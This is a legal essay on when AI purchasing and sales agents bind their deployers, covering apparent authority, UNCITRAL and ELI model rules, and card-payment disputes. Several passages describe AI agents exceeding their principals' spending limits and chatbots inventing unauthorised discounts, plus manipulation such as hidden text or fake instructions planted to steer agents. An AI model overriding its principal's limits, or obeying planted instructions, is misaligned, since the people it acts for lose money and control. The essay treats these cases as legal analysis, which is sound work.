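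Most of the judges held that the trades stood. A program like B2C2's has no knowledge, so they looked at what its programmer knew when he wrote it. The trades would have been open to challenge if he had set the price knowing that only someone making a mistake would accept it, and had meant to profit from that. They found that he had not. Jonathan Mance, dissenting, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. Such a trader would surely have thought that something had gone badly wrong.

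The majority's test suits programs that always respond to the same data in the same way, as the judges stressed these programs did. It suits a sales agent built on a language model much less well. Nobody at the supplier decides in advance how such an agent will respond to a strange order, so a court that asks what the programmer had in mind will usually find nothing relevant. The agent might even write in its working that an order looks like an error, and then accept it. If only the programmer's knowledge counts, that note is irrelevant, which seems too generous to the supplier. Kolt points out that how to determine what an AI agent "knows" is still an open scientific question. Mance's test has the advantage that a court can apply it without resolving that question.

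### The rules for automated contracts

American legislation establishes that software can form contracts, but it leaves most of these disputes unresolved. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999, is law in almost every US state. Under section 14, two parties' electronic agents can form a contract even if no human knew of or reviewed what they did. Under the official comments, an "electronic agent" is a tool despite its name, and whoever employs it is responsible for its results because it "has no independent volition of its own".

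According to Seng and Tan, the drafters recognized in their comments that this might not remain true, because programs might learn from experience and devise new instructions for themselves. The drafters suggested that courts could then interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly. Seng and Tan saw no need for this in 2021, but the case for it is stronger now.

The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also protects contracts made by electronic agents, but only if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act does not define when an action is attributable. A company could therefore accept that software can make contracts and still deny that a particular order was its own.

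UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations body for international trade law, gives a fuller answer in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which it adopted in 2024 but which has no force until a country enacts it. Under article 7, any attribution procedure that the parties have agreed applies first, and the rules of an online marketplace can provide one. Otherwise, the action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". That person need not have known about the particular order, and an unexpected result is not enough to avoid attribution. UNCITRAL's guide describes automated systems as tools, but adds that article 7 is not meant to displace agency law, since the person using a system may be acting for someone else.

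Article 8 deals with unexpected actions. It is optional, because some of those involved in the drafting thought existing law could cope and feared that a special rule would interfere with it. Where a country adopts it, the supplier cannot rely on the order if two things are true:

- The company could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The supplier knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the company did not expect it.

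A company that put its £10,000 cap only in a prompt may fail the first test, because models often miss such instructions. A company whose enforced cap failed because of a software fault has a better argument. But either company will struggle with the second test, because the supplier could not see the cap and had little reason to think the order unexpected. The article also covers interference by third parties, but if an attacker's hidden text made the agent place the order, the company would still have to show that the supplier should have realised something was wrong.

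Article 8 is a sensible compromise. It treats the order as the company's own, as the tool view does, but a supplier that ignores obvious warning signs can lose. The result is close to apparent authority, without treating software as a person. Article 8 leaves open how to judge the supplier's knowledge when its side is automated too. UNCITRAL considered a rule based on how a party designed and deployed its system, but left the question to judges.

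### Finding the person behind the agent

In the packaging dispute, attribution is easy. A court following UNCITRAL's guide would consider who deployed the system, who controlled how it operated, who benefited, the nature of the contract and the usual practice between the parties. The company deployed the agent, gave it a budget and received the boxes. The company is the user even if it rents the agent from a provider.

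Deciding whose agent it is becomes harder when a consumer uses an agent that a provider runs. The position paper *Agents Aren't Agents* sets out several possible arrangements. If someone tells Alaska Airlines' own AI agent to book a flight from San Francisco to Seattle for under $300, the agent belongs to the airline and the traveller is the counterparty. The $300 limit is then not private, because the traveller has given it to the airline's own system. If the agent books a $340 seat, the airline can hardly say it couldn't have known about the limit.

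The paper's other main example is an imaginary literary agency, LitAI, which uses AI agents to pitch new authors' books to publishers. The author is the principal, and the company, LitAI, is the legal agent. The AI cannot be LitAI's subagent, because it cannot be liable to the author and because LitAI's instructions override the author's. The paper therefore concludes that LitAI should take full responsibility for what its AI does.

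This arrangement avoids the objection about legal personality because LitAI is a legal person, so a court could apply the ordinary rules of apparent authority to it. The counterparty could also sue LitAI for breach of its warranty of authority, a claim that is worthless against software.

Courts have shown some willingness to treat a provider as an agent. Blycha and colleagues cite *Mobley v Workday* (2024), in which a federal court in California let a claim proceed on the basis that a company selling AI screening software had acted as an employer's agent. The case concerned discrimination, so it does not decide whether a shopping provider can bind its users to a purchase. Providers may deny in their terms of service that they are anyone's agent, but American courts look at the facts of the relationship as well as its label.

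Suppose a shopper tells a provider's agent to spend at most $500, and the provider has barred the agent from buying from unvetted sellers. The agent spends $650 with an unvetted seller. The seller saw neither limit and had no reason to suspect one from an ordinary $650 purchase. The shopper should usually be liable to the seller, then seek to recover the loss from the provider. UNCITRAL's Model Law leaves the shopper's claim against the provider to other law.

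Who should ultimately bear the loss may depend on what went wrong. Chopra and White discussed an eBay user whose agent bids up to a maximum price, and distinguished three kinds of error. In a specification error, the user enters the wrong maximum. In an induction error, the agent makes a contract that the user did not authorise and objects to. In a malfunction, a fault stops the software from following the user's rules. They would make the user bear the loss from a specification error, but let whoever first suffers a loss from an induction error or a malfunction recover it from eBay, which has the most control over the agent.

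Seng and Tan reach the same result for malfunctions without agency law, because eBay develops and operates all the software. But they would generally hold the user responsible for induction errors. For modern agents, that disagreement matters more than the one about malfunctions. An agent that misjudges what its user wants may be working exactly as its provider designed it, and the user had no practical way to correct its judgment beforehand.

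Kolt explains that a human agent can usually appoint a subagent only in an emergency or if the principal seems to consent, whereas some AI agents routinely create others. If the packaging company's agent passes the order to a second agent without passing on the cap, a strict analogy with agency law would leave it unclear whether the company ever agreed to the second agent. The tool view is simpler and works better here, because it treats the company as using two programs instead of one, and the supplier does not need to know how many there are.

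### Agreeing on different rules in advance

Businesses that trade regularly can settle much of this by contract. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) provides draft terms for them, written in a joint project of UNCITRAL and the European Law Institute (ELI), which proposes legal reforms. The draft dates from May 2026, and ELI has not yet approved it. By default, each party bears the legal effects of what its own system does, but the draft offers several ways of excusing a party from an "unexpected outcome".

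The definition of that phrase could decide the packaging dispute. One possible definition covers any action that departs from the limits written into the contract, which both sides can read. Another covers any action that departs from the parameters the user set "in accordance with this contract". If the contract let the company choose its own spending cap, the second definition could release it from the £18,000 order even though the supplier never saw the cap. A supplier should be very wary of agreeing to the second definition.

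Another version in the draft lets the company choose whether to accept an unexpected order, as long as it gives prompt notice. Like ratification, this lets the company see how prices move before it decides. The supplier is safer under a version that keeps the company bound unless it promptly objects.

### Whether consumers should face the same rule

The Turquand rule is a poor basis for binding consumers, because a household has no board or minute book. A shopper may be able to type in a budget, but cannot read the provider's instructions to the agent or test how reliably it obeys.

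Agency law, by contrast, has always applied to individuals as well as companies. Someone who sends a friend to buy a used car, and sets a price limit the seller doesn't know about, may have to honour a deal above that limit. Merchants also often can't tell whether an agent is buying for a person or a business. If consumers could cancel any purchase by pointing to a budget the merchant never saw, merchants would have good reason to turn away consumers' agents or demand confirmation of every order.

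It seems fair to hold consumers to ordinary purchases of the kind they sent the agent to make, provided they have a real claim against the provider when the agent disobeys. Consumers often lack such a claim. *Agents Aren't Agents* notes that providers market these products as personal assistants, while their terms may cap liability, require arbitration and rule out class actions. A consumer could therefore owe the merchant for the agent's mistake and recover nothing from the provider.

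ELI's 2025 model rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts address the two relationships together, covering both the contract under which a consumer obtains an assistant and the effects of using it to buy things. UNCITRAL's Model Law covers only the use of automated systems to make and perform contracts. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner warn that the law on unfair terms would require changes to their business terms before anyone used them with consumers.

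Existing consumer law helps in some cases. Under section 10 of UETA, an individual who makes an error when dealing with a merchant's automated system can sometimes undo the transaction if the system gave no chance to correct it. But the section covers an error "made by the individual", which fits a shopper who types 100 instead of 10 better than one whose agent does so. EU law is more useful because it lets consumers withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. A shopper in Berlin whose agent buys overpriced headphones can usually send them back. If the agent books a hotel for the wrong dates, the right to withdraw does not apply, so the shopper will have to rely on the hotel's cancellation policy or a claim against the provider.

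## Testing whether the counterparty's reliance was reasonable

Suppose a court accepts that an AI agent's acts can bind the company that deployed it. The packaging supplier must still show that it had good reason to rely on this agent for this £18,000 order. The rules of apparent authority supply a test, which comes down to four questions:

1. What did the deployer, as opposed to the agent, do to hold the agent out as acting for it?
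2. Is the transaction of a kind and size that is usual for the agent's role?
3. Did the counterparty in fact believe that the agent had authority?
4. Did anything put the counterparty on inquiry and, if so, did it ask?

The Ninth Circuit's *4.6 Apparent Agency*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western United States, requires the claimant to prove that the principal caused the claimant's belief in the agent's authority "by representation or action", that the claimant relied on this to its detriment, and that it had good reason to rely on it. The principal need not have intended to cause the belief, which matters for a company that never considered what its agent's login would suggest to suppliers.

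A court that treats the agent as a tool would still need to ask some questions about whether the counterparty's reliance was reasonable. McDermott Will & Emery's *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts* (2024) compares chatbots to vending machines and parking meters, but concludes that a chatbot's power to bind a company depends on whether customers reasonably understand that the company has authorised it.

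There is little case law on AI agents, so most of the answers have to come from cases about people. *Rogue AI Agents Won’t Be Testifying—You Will*, an April 2026 survey by the law firm Venable, notes that US courts have not yet ruled definitively on whether a company is responsible for an agent that exceeds its set limits.

### What the deployer did

Past dealings are usually the best evidence that reliance was reasonable. The Privy Council explained in the *East Asia* case that a principal commonly represents an agent's authority by letting the agent make contracts of a particular kind. A company does this when it pays for six orders placed by the same purchasing agent. RPC's *Hidden owners, ostensible authority and the Duomatic principle* describes another Privy Council case, in which a firm took instructions about a power of attorney from an intermediary without checking his authority.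 The firm had acted reasonably because the owner had authorised earlier instructions of the same kind that came through him.

The counterparty must have known of the evidence before it made the deal. PT Satria pointed to two memoranda that the same directors had signed with a different developer, but nothing showed that it had seen them before signing its own agreement. Its earlier talks with those directors did not help either, because they had ended without a contract. Similarly, months of price enquiries by a company's agent would do little to show that a supplier's reliance was reasonable. The agent's earlier purchase of £50,000 of pallets from another seller would not help if the supplier learned of it only in court.

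Branding shows whose agent it is, but much less about what the agent may agree to. McDermott Will & Emery imagine a chatbot that customers open through a link labelled "Problem with your order?". A customer could fairly expect it to arrange a replacement, but the link is no reason to think it can negotiate the price of the next order. Taylor Wessing (2026) reports consumer law guidance from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority that businesses are responsible for what their AI agents do, even if someone else designed or supplied them.

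Credentials are harder to interpret. The law firm FBT Gibbons says a merchant relies on "a stack of signals", which might include a logged-in session, a platform's credential, a payment authorisation and a purchase history. A valid login suggests the session is genuine, and a valid payment authorisation suggests the card works, but neither proves that the company wanted this product at this price. The firm also notes that the platform running the agent may have selected these signals, so the merchant may have seen almost nothing that came directly from the principal.

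It seems fair to count signals that the company set up, even if they arrive through a platform, because the company chose the platform and connected its account. But a "verified agent" badge that the platform gives to every customer is no evidence of what this company wanted.

### Why the agent's own word does not count

Apparent authority has to come from the principal, so an agent cannot create it by claiming to have authority, even when the claim is detailed and plausible. In *Armagas v Mundogas* (House of Lords, 1986, available on BAILII), a Mundogas employee, Magelssen, agreed that the company would sell a ship for $5.75 million and charter it back for three years. The buyers' representatives did not think a man in his position could usually agree to such a charter, but a fellow conspirator told them that he had sought and obtained specific permission. This was false, and the charter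 did not bind Mundogas.

An exception applies to agents whose job includes passing on decisions. In *Kelly v Fraser* (2012), which the Privy Council discussed in *East Asia*, the judges accepted that an employer may hold someone out as the person who tells outsiders that it has approved a transaction, even if that person has no power to approve anything. If the packaging company tells suppliers that its agent will confirm when a manager has approved a large order, it should have to honour the order even if the agent's confirmation is false.

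AI agents make the rule harder to apply because the deployer may have written the agent's words. When a human buyer boasts about a spending limit, the words are the buyer's own. But when a chatbot opens with "I can place, change and cancel orders for you", somebody at the company may have written that sentence, which would make it the company's own representation. At the other extreme, a customer keeps pressing the chatbot until it generates "Yes, I can approve that", which nobody at the company wrote or approved.

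Crockford and Ryan (2025), in *AI agents*, describe a company that puts an agent on its website with instructions to handle queries and encourage sales. The agent offers a visitor a discount that the company would not typically give. Crockford and Ryan think the visitor is likely to take the offer as legitimate, and that the instruction to encourage sales might even give the agent implied authority to make it.

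It makes more sense to judge reliance by the job the company publicly gave the agent than by whether the company wrote the text or the agent generated it. Both kinds of text appear in the same window under the same logo, and the customer cannot tell which is which. If the company offers a chatbot as its source of information on fares, as Air Canada did in *Moffatt*, customers can rely on what the chatbot tells them about fares, whoever wrote the sentence, but they have much less reason to rely on what it tells them about its own powers.

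### Whether the deal is usual, and whether the counterparty believed in it

Software that makes purchases has no recognised usual authority, so a court will probably have to look at the job the deployer gave the agent and at what the same buyer has done before.

The kind of deal can matter more than its size. In *Athena v Superdrug*, a judgment available from the National Archives, a supplier claimed almost £980,000 because Superdrug had bought less than an alleged minimum quantity. Superdrug argued, among other defences, that its employee had no authority to commit it to any minimum. An agent that buys boxes every month may appear to have authority to buy more, but committing the company to buy 100,000 a year is a different kind of deal.

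A deal can also be ordinary even though the deployer hates the result. KSL's *What is a company's obligation when AI chatbot makes a promise* describes Robert Brown, an American customer who asked his warranty company's chatbot for the maximum payout of $3,000. The chatbot agreed. According to Brown, his contract let the company pay him instead of repairing or replacing the item, so the chatbot had apparently made a routine claims decision. Brown therefore has a much stronger case for reasonable reliance than a shopper who talks a bot into a special price.

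In an example from FBT Gibbons, an office tells its agent to reorder the usual printer toner, but the agent buys a substitute from a new merchant and pays extra for overnight delivery. The order looks unremarkable to the merchant, and any misunderstanding of "usual" is an internal matter for the office. The merchant would have more trouble showing that the office held the agent out as authorized, since it has no past orders to rely on and may have little more than a working payment card.

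The counterparty must also have believed that the agent had authority. Few suppliers think about this consciously, and a court shouldn't expect them to. If a supplier ships to an account because the company has always paid for what that account ordered, it has relied on the company's conduct. But Lord Scott remarked in *Criterion Properties v Stratford* (2004) that anyone with reason to believe a deal is against the principal's commercial interests will struggle to claim credibly that they thought the agent had authority.

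American and English law may differ over what must follow from the counterparty's belief. The Ninth Circuit's instruction requires the counterparty to have suffered a detriment, whereas the Privy Council's account requires only that it acted on the representation by entering the contract. A supplier that has packed and shipped the boxes meets both requirements. If the company cancels its agent's order before the supplier starts filling it, the company has a defence under the American version but not the English one.

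### Warning signs with AI agents

A counterparty loses protection if the facts would have led a reasonable person to ask about the agent's authority and the counterparty didn't ask. Four kinds of fact are especially relevant when the agent is software.

An order's size alone has not always been enough to raise suspicion, although an order far larger than earlier ones may be an error. In *Pharmed Medicare Private Ltd v Univar Ltd* (2002), Univar argued that two of its managers had no authority to make contracts for such large quantities. The English Court of Appeal held that the disputed contract bound Univar, and thought this clear enough to decide without a trial. Lord Justice Longmore found "nothing remotely comparable" in Univar's case to the facts of *Houghton*, where one company's money was paying another's debts, or *Underwood*, where a director was banking his company's cheques as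 his own.

Whether reliance was reasonable is easier to judge when the price is absurd. Jalopnik's *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* (2026) describes an earlier case in which a user tricked a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot into agreeing to sell him a Tahoe, a large SUV, for $1. No buyer could believe that the dealer had authorised that price.

In the article's main story, the disputed price was plausible. Zack Giacomelli asked BMW Toronto whether it would buy back his car, and "Quinn from BMW Toronto" texted him an offer of $27,162.79, exactly what he owed on his loan. He countered with $28,500. Quinn replied that this seemed reasonable and that the team would consider it. Then a salesperson called to say that Quinn was an AI chatbot that had made a mistake, and that the real offer was $20,000. The dealer honoured the original figure only after the broadcaster CBC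 contacted it.

The sales manager explained that Quinn could only relay offers from human staff, and had mistaken the loan balance for such an offer. This explanation tends to help Giacomelli, because a chatbot that relays human decisions is much like the employee in *Kelly v Fraser*, whom the employer held out as the person to announce its decisions. Giacomelli also had little reason to suspect an error. A buy-back price that matches a loan to the cent is slightly odd, but a dealer might well offer to clear a customer's debt.

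The dealers' association UCDA nevertheless thinks there was no enforceable contract, because Giacomelli made a counteroffer instead of accepting and the dealer then withdrew. That is probably right, but the reason has nothing to do with the chatbot's authority. If Giacomelli had replied "yes", he would have had a good claim.

Contradictory messages are another warning sign, at least in business dealings. If a purchasing agent orders 500 boxes, changes the order to 5,000 and then confirms 500 "as agreed", the supplier does not know what the company wants and should find out. A consumer deserves more leeway, as in *Moffatt*, where the chatbot contradicted the airline's web page.

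The fourth warning sign is that the counterparty manipulated the agent with crafted text. AI agents are vulnerable to this. Desai and Riedl mention an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic let an agent run a small shop, where it was tricked into stocking tungsten cubes and sold items at a loss. A buyer who pastes in a fake message from the manager, or text that the model will mistake for its own instructions, knows that the price came from the trick and so has no honest belief in the agent's authority.

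A customer who haggles by offering to buy twice as much for 10% off is giving the seller a reason to agree, even if the seller turns out to be a program. A useful test for distinguishing haggling from manipulation is whether the same words could have persuaded a competent human salesperson who understood the business. If they work only because of a quirk in how the model processes text, the customer should not keep the bargain.

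### The chatbot that gave an 80% discount

A case from early 2026 raises most of these points. The owner of a small UK business described it on a Reddit legal advice forum, so only his side is known. According to dev.ua's *A shopper in Britain convinced an AI assistant*, his website's chatbot answered questions between 6 p.m. and 9 a.m., when he was away, and could register orders and collect contact details. It had worked well for more than six months.

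One customer then talked to the chatbot for about an hour. He got it to demonstrate its skill with percentages, moved on to percentage discounts on a theoretical order, and acted impressed. The chatbot made up a code for 25% off and later raised the discount to 80%. When the checkout rejected the code, the customer wrote it in the order's comments and asked for the discount. He had ordered more than £8,000 of goods and paid a deposit. The owner cancelled the order and refunded him, although he had threatened to sue.

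The shop had held the chatbot out as able to take orders, which gives the customer's claim some support. But hardly any shop lets a sales assistant take 80% off an order of that size. It is also hard to believe the customer thought the owner had approved a discount he obtained through an hour of flattery and hypothetical sums. Even if he did, he should have asked the owner when the shop's own checkout refused the code.

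The customer should lose. His best argument is that he did ask, by putting the code where the owner would see it, and that the shop took his deposit. But this works against him, because requesting a discount in the comments suggests he knew somebody still had to agree to it, and taking an automatic deposit is not agreement.

In *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, Hinojosa accepts that the customer's conduct makes this dispute easier to resolve, but argues that apparent authority should still generally hold businesses to what their customer service chatbots promise. Businesses choose the chatbot, set its procedures and can monitor it, while customers can't tell which promises the business has authorised. That argument is convincing for a customer who receives an unprompted offer of 10% off and uses a code that works, but it would go too far if it protected people who set out to make the chatbot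 fail.

### Does "this assistant has limited authority" give notice?

Many deployers will try to protect themselves with a general disclaimer that the agent's authority is limited. Every agent has limited authority, including every human employee, so the counterparty learns almost nothing new from the disclaimer. It gives notice that some order might exceed a limit, but not that the order in question does.

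The law usually requires notice that the particular act exceeds the agent's authority, not just that the agent has limits. A Northern Irish court set out the rule in a judgment published by Judiciary NI: an agent's unauthorised act does not bind the principal towards people who have notice that the agent is exceeding its authority "in doing the act". A supplier that reads "limits apply" and receives a normal order does not have that notice.

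The *Bills of Exchange Act 1882* makes an exception for agents who sign a bill of exchange (a written order to pay money) "by procuration", usually shortened to "per pro" or "p.p.". Under section 25, this form of signature "operates as notice that the agent has but a limited authority to sign", and it binds the principal only if the agent was acting within its actual limits. The section therefore gives a general warning the effect that deployers want their disclaimers to have.

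A "per pro" signature on a bill gives notice that the agent's authority is limited, but it took a statute to give it that effect, and the statute covers only one type of document with a recognised formula. Someone offered such a bill can also ask for evidence of the agent's authority before paying for it, whereas a supplier that asked to see a purchasing agent's cap would usually be refused. Hinojosa would not let businesses rely on boilerplate disclaimers at all, particularly when the chatbot is their official service channel and speaks on their behalf.

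That is slightly too strict, because a disclaimer can still count as one of the circumstances, and a counterparty that has read it should be quicker to query something odd. Crockford and Ryan advise deployers to make an agent's limits clear, which is much safer than saying only that it has limits. The notice "This assistant cannot agree discounts" would have settled the 80% case without revealing any number the shop wanted to keep private.

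### When the counterparty is an AI agent too

The supplier may have no person watching its orders either. Its sales agent receives the £18,000 order, checks the stock and accepts within a second, so nobody at the supplier forms any belief or suspicion about the order.

As the nearest substitute for asking what the supplier believed, a court can ask whether the supplier's system accepted the order because of something the company had provided, such as its login, account or payment record. If the system would have accepted the same order from any sender, the supplier did not rely on the company's conduct.

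To judge whether a supplier should have been suspicious, a court can use the objective approach that the Privy Council favoured in *East Asia*. The Privy Council pointed out that English law decides whether parties have made a contract by imagining a reasonable person with the background knowledge that would reasonably have been available to the parties. The court would ask what a reasonable supplier would have made of the information in its own system. If its records show three years of orders, none above £1,800, the supplier has that information whether or not its software compared the figures.

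Under an objective test, as under Mance's test in *Quoine*, the court need not decide what a language model knows or ascribe intentions to it. Desai and Riedl fear that talk of AI programs' intentions leads people to credit software with human abilities, and they criticise Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin for arguing that the law should ascribe intentions to such programs. A supplier would also gain nothing under an objective test by building a sales agent that never looks for errors.

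The test could be too strict. A sales agent could search a customer's entire order history, its published accounts and the week's news before accepting each order, which no human clerk would do. The fair standard is the checks that are easy and normal for systems of that type. Comparing an order with the customer's earlier ones surely qualifies, but reading its accounts doesn't. If the agent flags an order as a likely mistake and accepts it anyway, the flag should count against the supplier, as a clerk's note would.

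A sales agent that checks the purchasing agent's authority by messaging it will get only that agent's own claim. Unless the company has provided signed proof of the purchasing agent's limits, the sales agent has to ask a person or system that the purchasing agent does not control.

The same issue arises with notices. Cripps' *Artificial acceptance* (2026) considers whether consumers are bound by terms that an AI system accepted for them, perhaps without asking them. If the packaging company writes to tell its supplier that orders above £10,000 need a manager's confirmation, and only the supplier's software reads the message, the supplier should count as having notice because it chose to have software read its post. Text that the company hides in a web page's code, where no person would think to look, should not count as notice unless both sides have agreed to exchange notices that way.

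Counterparties' agents can also be manipulative. In November 2026, Radar Digital's *Chinese store calls for end to repetitive negotiations with Qwen AI* reported that shoppers were using Alibaba's AI system, Qwen, to negotiate discounts, and that one store had asked them to stop because the repeated requests were overloading its customer service agents. Repeated requests alone are not manipulative, and a store can limit how often it answers. But suppose a shopper's assistant, without being asked, feeds the store's chatbot a fake instruction and gets 80% off. The shopper is personally innocent but should not keep the discount, because people who use software to bargain for them should answer for how it bargains, just as deployers must.

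### The £18,000 order in three versions

In the first version, the company has bought between £15,000 and £20,000 of packaging every quarter for three years. It then connects a purchasing agent to the same account, with a private £10,000 cap, and the agent orders £18,000 of boxes. The supplier should win, because the company gave the agent an account with a history of similar orders and nothing about this one looks wrong.

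The company's best reply is that its human buyers placed those earlier orders. It can argue that authority belongs to a role, and that the supplier had no reason to assume new software had a purchasing manager's authority. This argument has some force if the company told the supplier about the change. But at most, the company said that the agent would now place its orders, and a supplier would naturally take that to mean the usual orders.

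Suppose instead that the company has never spent more than £1,800 at a time. The £18,000 order is then at least ten times as large as any before it, and looks very much like £1,800 with an extra zero. The supplier should probably lose if it ships without asking. Quantity errors are among the most obvious risks of automated orders, the supplier could have compared the order with its own records, and a short email to the company would have resolved the doubt before the goods shipped.

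*Pharmed* is a serious obstacle to that result, because large quantities did not put the seller on inquiry there. Businesses sometimes grow, win a big contract or stock up for Christmas. In 1895 Lord Justice Lindley warned that extending constructive notice to commercial dealings would mean "paralyzing the trade of the country", and a duty to query every large order would be a step toward that. If the supplier knew of a reason for the increase, such as a bulk discount it had just advertised, it should win. It would also have a good chance under the more lenient Hong Kong test, since it was honest and at worst careless. Without an explanation, though, a tenfold jump in an order from a program is more suspicious than the same jump from a manager, who would normally notice the total before sending it.

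In the last version, the buying history is the same as in the first, but the company has emailed the supplier to say that its purchasing agent is subject to limits, without giving a figure or explaining how to check an order. The supplier should still win, because an £18,000 order was normal for this customer and nothing in the email suggested that it was too large. The result would change if the company had also said that orders above £10,000 needed confirmation. It might also change if the order had been ten times the usual size, because the supplier would then have had reason to think the warning applied to it.

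The company can respond that the supplier knew a limit existed, could have asked about it, and chose to take the risk. The rule for "per pro" signatures shows that putting this risk on the supplier is not absurd. But if a bare warning that a limit exists were enough, every deployer would send one, and suppliers would have to confirm every order or bear the loss whenever an order exceeded a cap they couldn't see.

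## Recovering the money after an agent overspends

In the packaging dispute, the supplier shipped first and invoiced later, so the company still has its £18,000 and the supplier must sue for it. If the agent had paid by card, the supplier would have the money and the company would be trying to get it back. Shopping agents usually pay when they order, so a consumer who objects to a purchase tends to go first to their bank or card issuer.

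The bank will decide whether payment law entitles the customer to recover the money, not whether the contract is binding. These questions have different tests, so their answers can differ for the same purchase.

Suppose a shopper tells an AI agent to buy a camera for at most $300 and gives it a way to pay. The agent buys a $900 camera from an online shop, which doesn't know about the limit and ships the camera the same day. Many cameras cost $900, and nothing about the order looks odd.

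### When the contract and the payment come apart

The shopper may well owe the shop $900, because the shop had no reason to doubt an ordinary order. But if the shopper disputes the charge and the card issuer sides with them, the card network can take the $900 back from the shop (a chargeback). A chargeback doesn't cancel the contract, so the shop could still sue the shopper for the price. Few shops would sue over $900, so the result of the card dispute is often final.

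Suppose instead that the agent's order included a delivery note saying "budget $300". The shop should have asked before charging $900, so it probably has no contract with the shopper. But if the shopper paid by debit card, the bank may have no duty to refund them, because they gave the agent the card. The shopper would then have to return the camera and claim the money from the shop.

FBT Gibbons expects payment firms to classify these disputes under whichever existing category fits best, such as an unauthorised payment or disputed merchandise. It calls the hard cases "misauthorized", meaning that the shopper delegated something to a genuine agent, but the purchase went beyond what the shopper meant.

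### US credit cards

Federal law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. Under Regulation Z (*§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*), use is unauthorised if the user is not the cardholder and has no "actual, implied, or apparent authority", and the cardholder receives no benefit. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official comments on the rule, state law determines whether the user had authority, so a card issuer may face much the same question about apparent authority as a court deciding on the contract.

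Under one comment, a cardholder who gives a card to a relative or coworker is liable if that person exceeds their authority, unless the cardholder has told the issuer that the person may no longer use it. This comes close to deciding the camera case, because an agent that goes $600 over budget is in much the same position as the coworker. Arguing that software is not a "person" probably won't help the shopper. If the agent is a tool, the cardholder made the purchase. If the firm running the agent used the card, that firm is a legal person, and the cardholder gave it the card.

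The shopper has a better case if an attacker caused the purchase. Under another comment, a transaction is unauthorised if someone "otherwise initiated the transaction, through fraud or robbery". That wording arguably covers a criminal who never obtains the card but hides text on a web page to make the agent buy something.

While the issuer investigates, the shopper can withhold the disputed $900 if they sent a written dispute in time. The issuer must conduct a reasonable investigation, and might compare the camera with the shopper's earlier purchases. If it concludes that the agent had authority, the shopper must pay the $900. The shop keeps its money unless the issuer starts a chargeback.

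The shopper could instead say that they never accepted the goods, or that the shop did not deliver them as agreed. The law firm Goodwin warns in *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) that people who dislike what their agent chose have an incentive to make this kind of complaint. If the issuer credits them, the merchant bears the loss in practice. Such a complaint about the camera should fail, because the shop sent exactly what the agent ordered.

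Regulation Z also lets a cardholder withhold payment by raising any defence they would have against the merchant, provided they first try in good faith to settle with the merchant. In most cases the purchase must exceed $50 and have taken place in the cardholder's home state or within 100 miles of their address. State law determines where an online purchase took place. Because this right creates no new defences, it won't help the shopper if the contract binds, but it would help if the shop had ignored the "budget $300" note.

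Companies have less protection. The $50 limit also applies to business cards, but an issuer that supplies ten or more cards for a company's employees can agree on different terms with the company.

### What the shop must prove in a chargeback

Card networks decide chargebacks under their own rules, and the evidence the shop needs depends on what the shopper alleges. Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026), a guide from a company that helps merchants fight chargebacks, distinguishes two kinds of claim.

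If the shopper says they never authorised the payment, the shop needs to show that the payment was properly authenticated. When a verified agent pays through a card network's agent programme, the issuer typically carries the fraud risk. If the agent typed the card number into the checkout, the shop bears the loss by default, as it does for other online card sales. The shop also has less evidence than usual, because the device and internet address belong to the agent's platform and there may be no browsing history.

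If the shopper accepts that the agent bought the camera but objects to the price, Chargeflow advises the shop to show that the order matched both the listing and the mandate, the signed record of what the shopper allowed. The shop can easily show that the order matched the listing, but a mandate would hurt its case by showing that the shopper allowed only $300. The shop's best answer is that nobody sent it the limit. It is unclear how much this will help, since TinyFish's *when the first agent purchase gets disputed* reports that the public Visa and Mastercard guides have no dispute code for agents and no field for a mandate's contents.

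A shop that loses the dispute loses $900 plus fees, and also the camera if the shopper does not return it. The dispute also counts towards the shop's chargeback record. Goodwin notes that merchants with high chargeback rates risk penalties, or losing the firm that processes their card payments.

### US debit cards and consumer bank transfers

The basic rule in Regulation E, which covers debit cards and most electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, is more favourable to the shopper. The eCFR, the US government's online collection of federal regulations, defines an unauthorised transfer as one that someone other than the consumer initiates "without actual authority" and from which the consumer receives no benefit. The definition does not mention apparent authority. The agent had actual authority to spend only $300, so the $900 payment looks unauthorised even if the shop behaved reasonably.

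An exception removes most of this protection. The definition excludes transfers by anyone the consumer gave the "access device" to, until the consumer tells the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. The official commentary applies the exception to a family member or coworker who exceeds the authority given, which makes the consumer fully liable. A shopper who typed a debit card number into an agent has very probably given it an access device.

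The exception applies less clearly to newer payment methods. The CFPB defines an access device as a card, code or other means of access "that may be used by the consumer" to initiate transfers. Some agents pay with a token, a substitute card number that works only for that agent. If the shopper cannot use the token, it may not be an access device, and the exception might not apply. The bank would reply that the form of access doesn't matter because the shopper gave the agent access to the account. No regulator has said how these definitions apply to AI agents.

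With a debit card, the $900 leaves the shopper's account immediately. The bank generally has ten business days to investigate, but can take longer if it provisionally returns the money. The bank must prove that the transfer was authorised, which it can probably do by showing that the shopper connected the card to the agent. If it succeeds, it takes back any provisional credit and the shopper bears the loss. The shop doesn't have to prove anything at this stage, because the dispute is between the shopper and the bank.

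Regulation E also lacks Regulation Z's right to raise complaints about the goods. The shopper may still be able to complain under the card networks' own chargeback rules, which often cover debit cards. Either way, the shopper should tell the bank at once that the agent is no longer allowed to pay. That won't undo the camera purchase, but it gives the shopper a much better claim if the agent later buys a lens.

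Several large American banks have tried to settle who is liable in their terms. *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026) reports that Citibank's new terms treat everything an outside agent does as the customer's own act, even if someone hacks the agent. Wells Fargo's new terms took effect on 24 November 2026. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Citi does not let third-party agents log in to customers' accounts, and that Bank of America is limiting their access while it works out who is liable for the payments they authorise.

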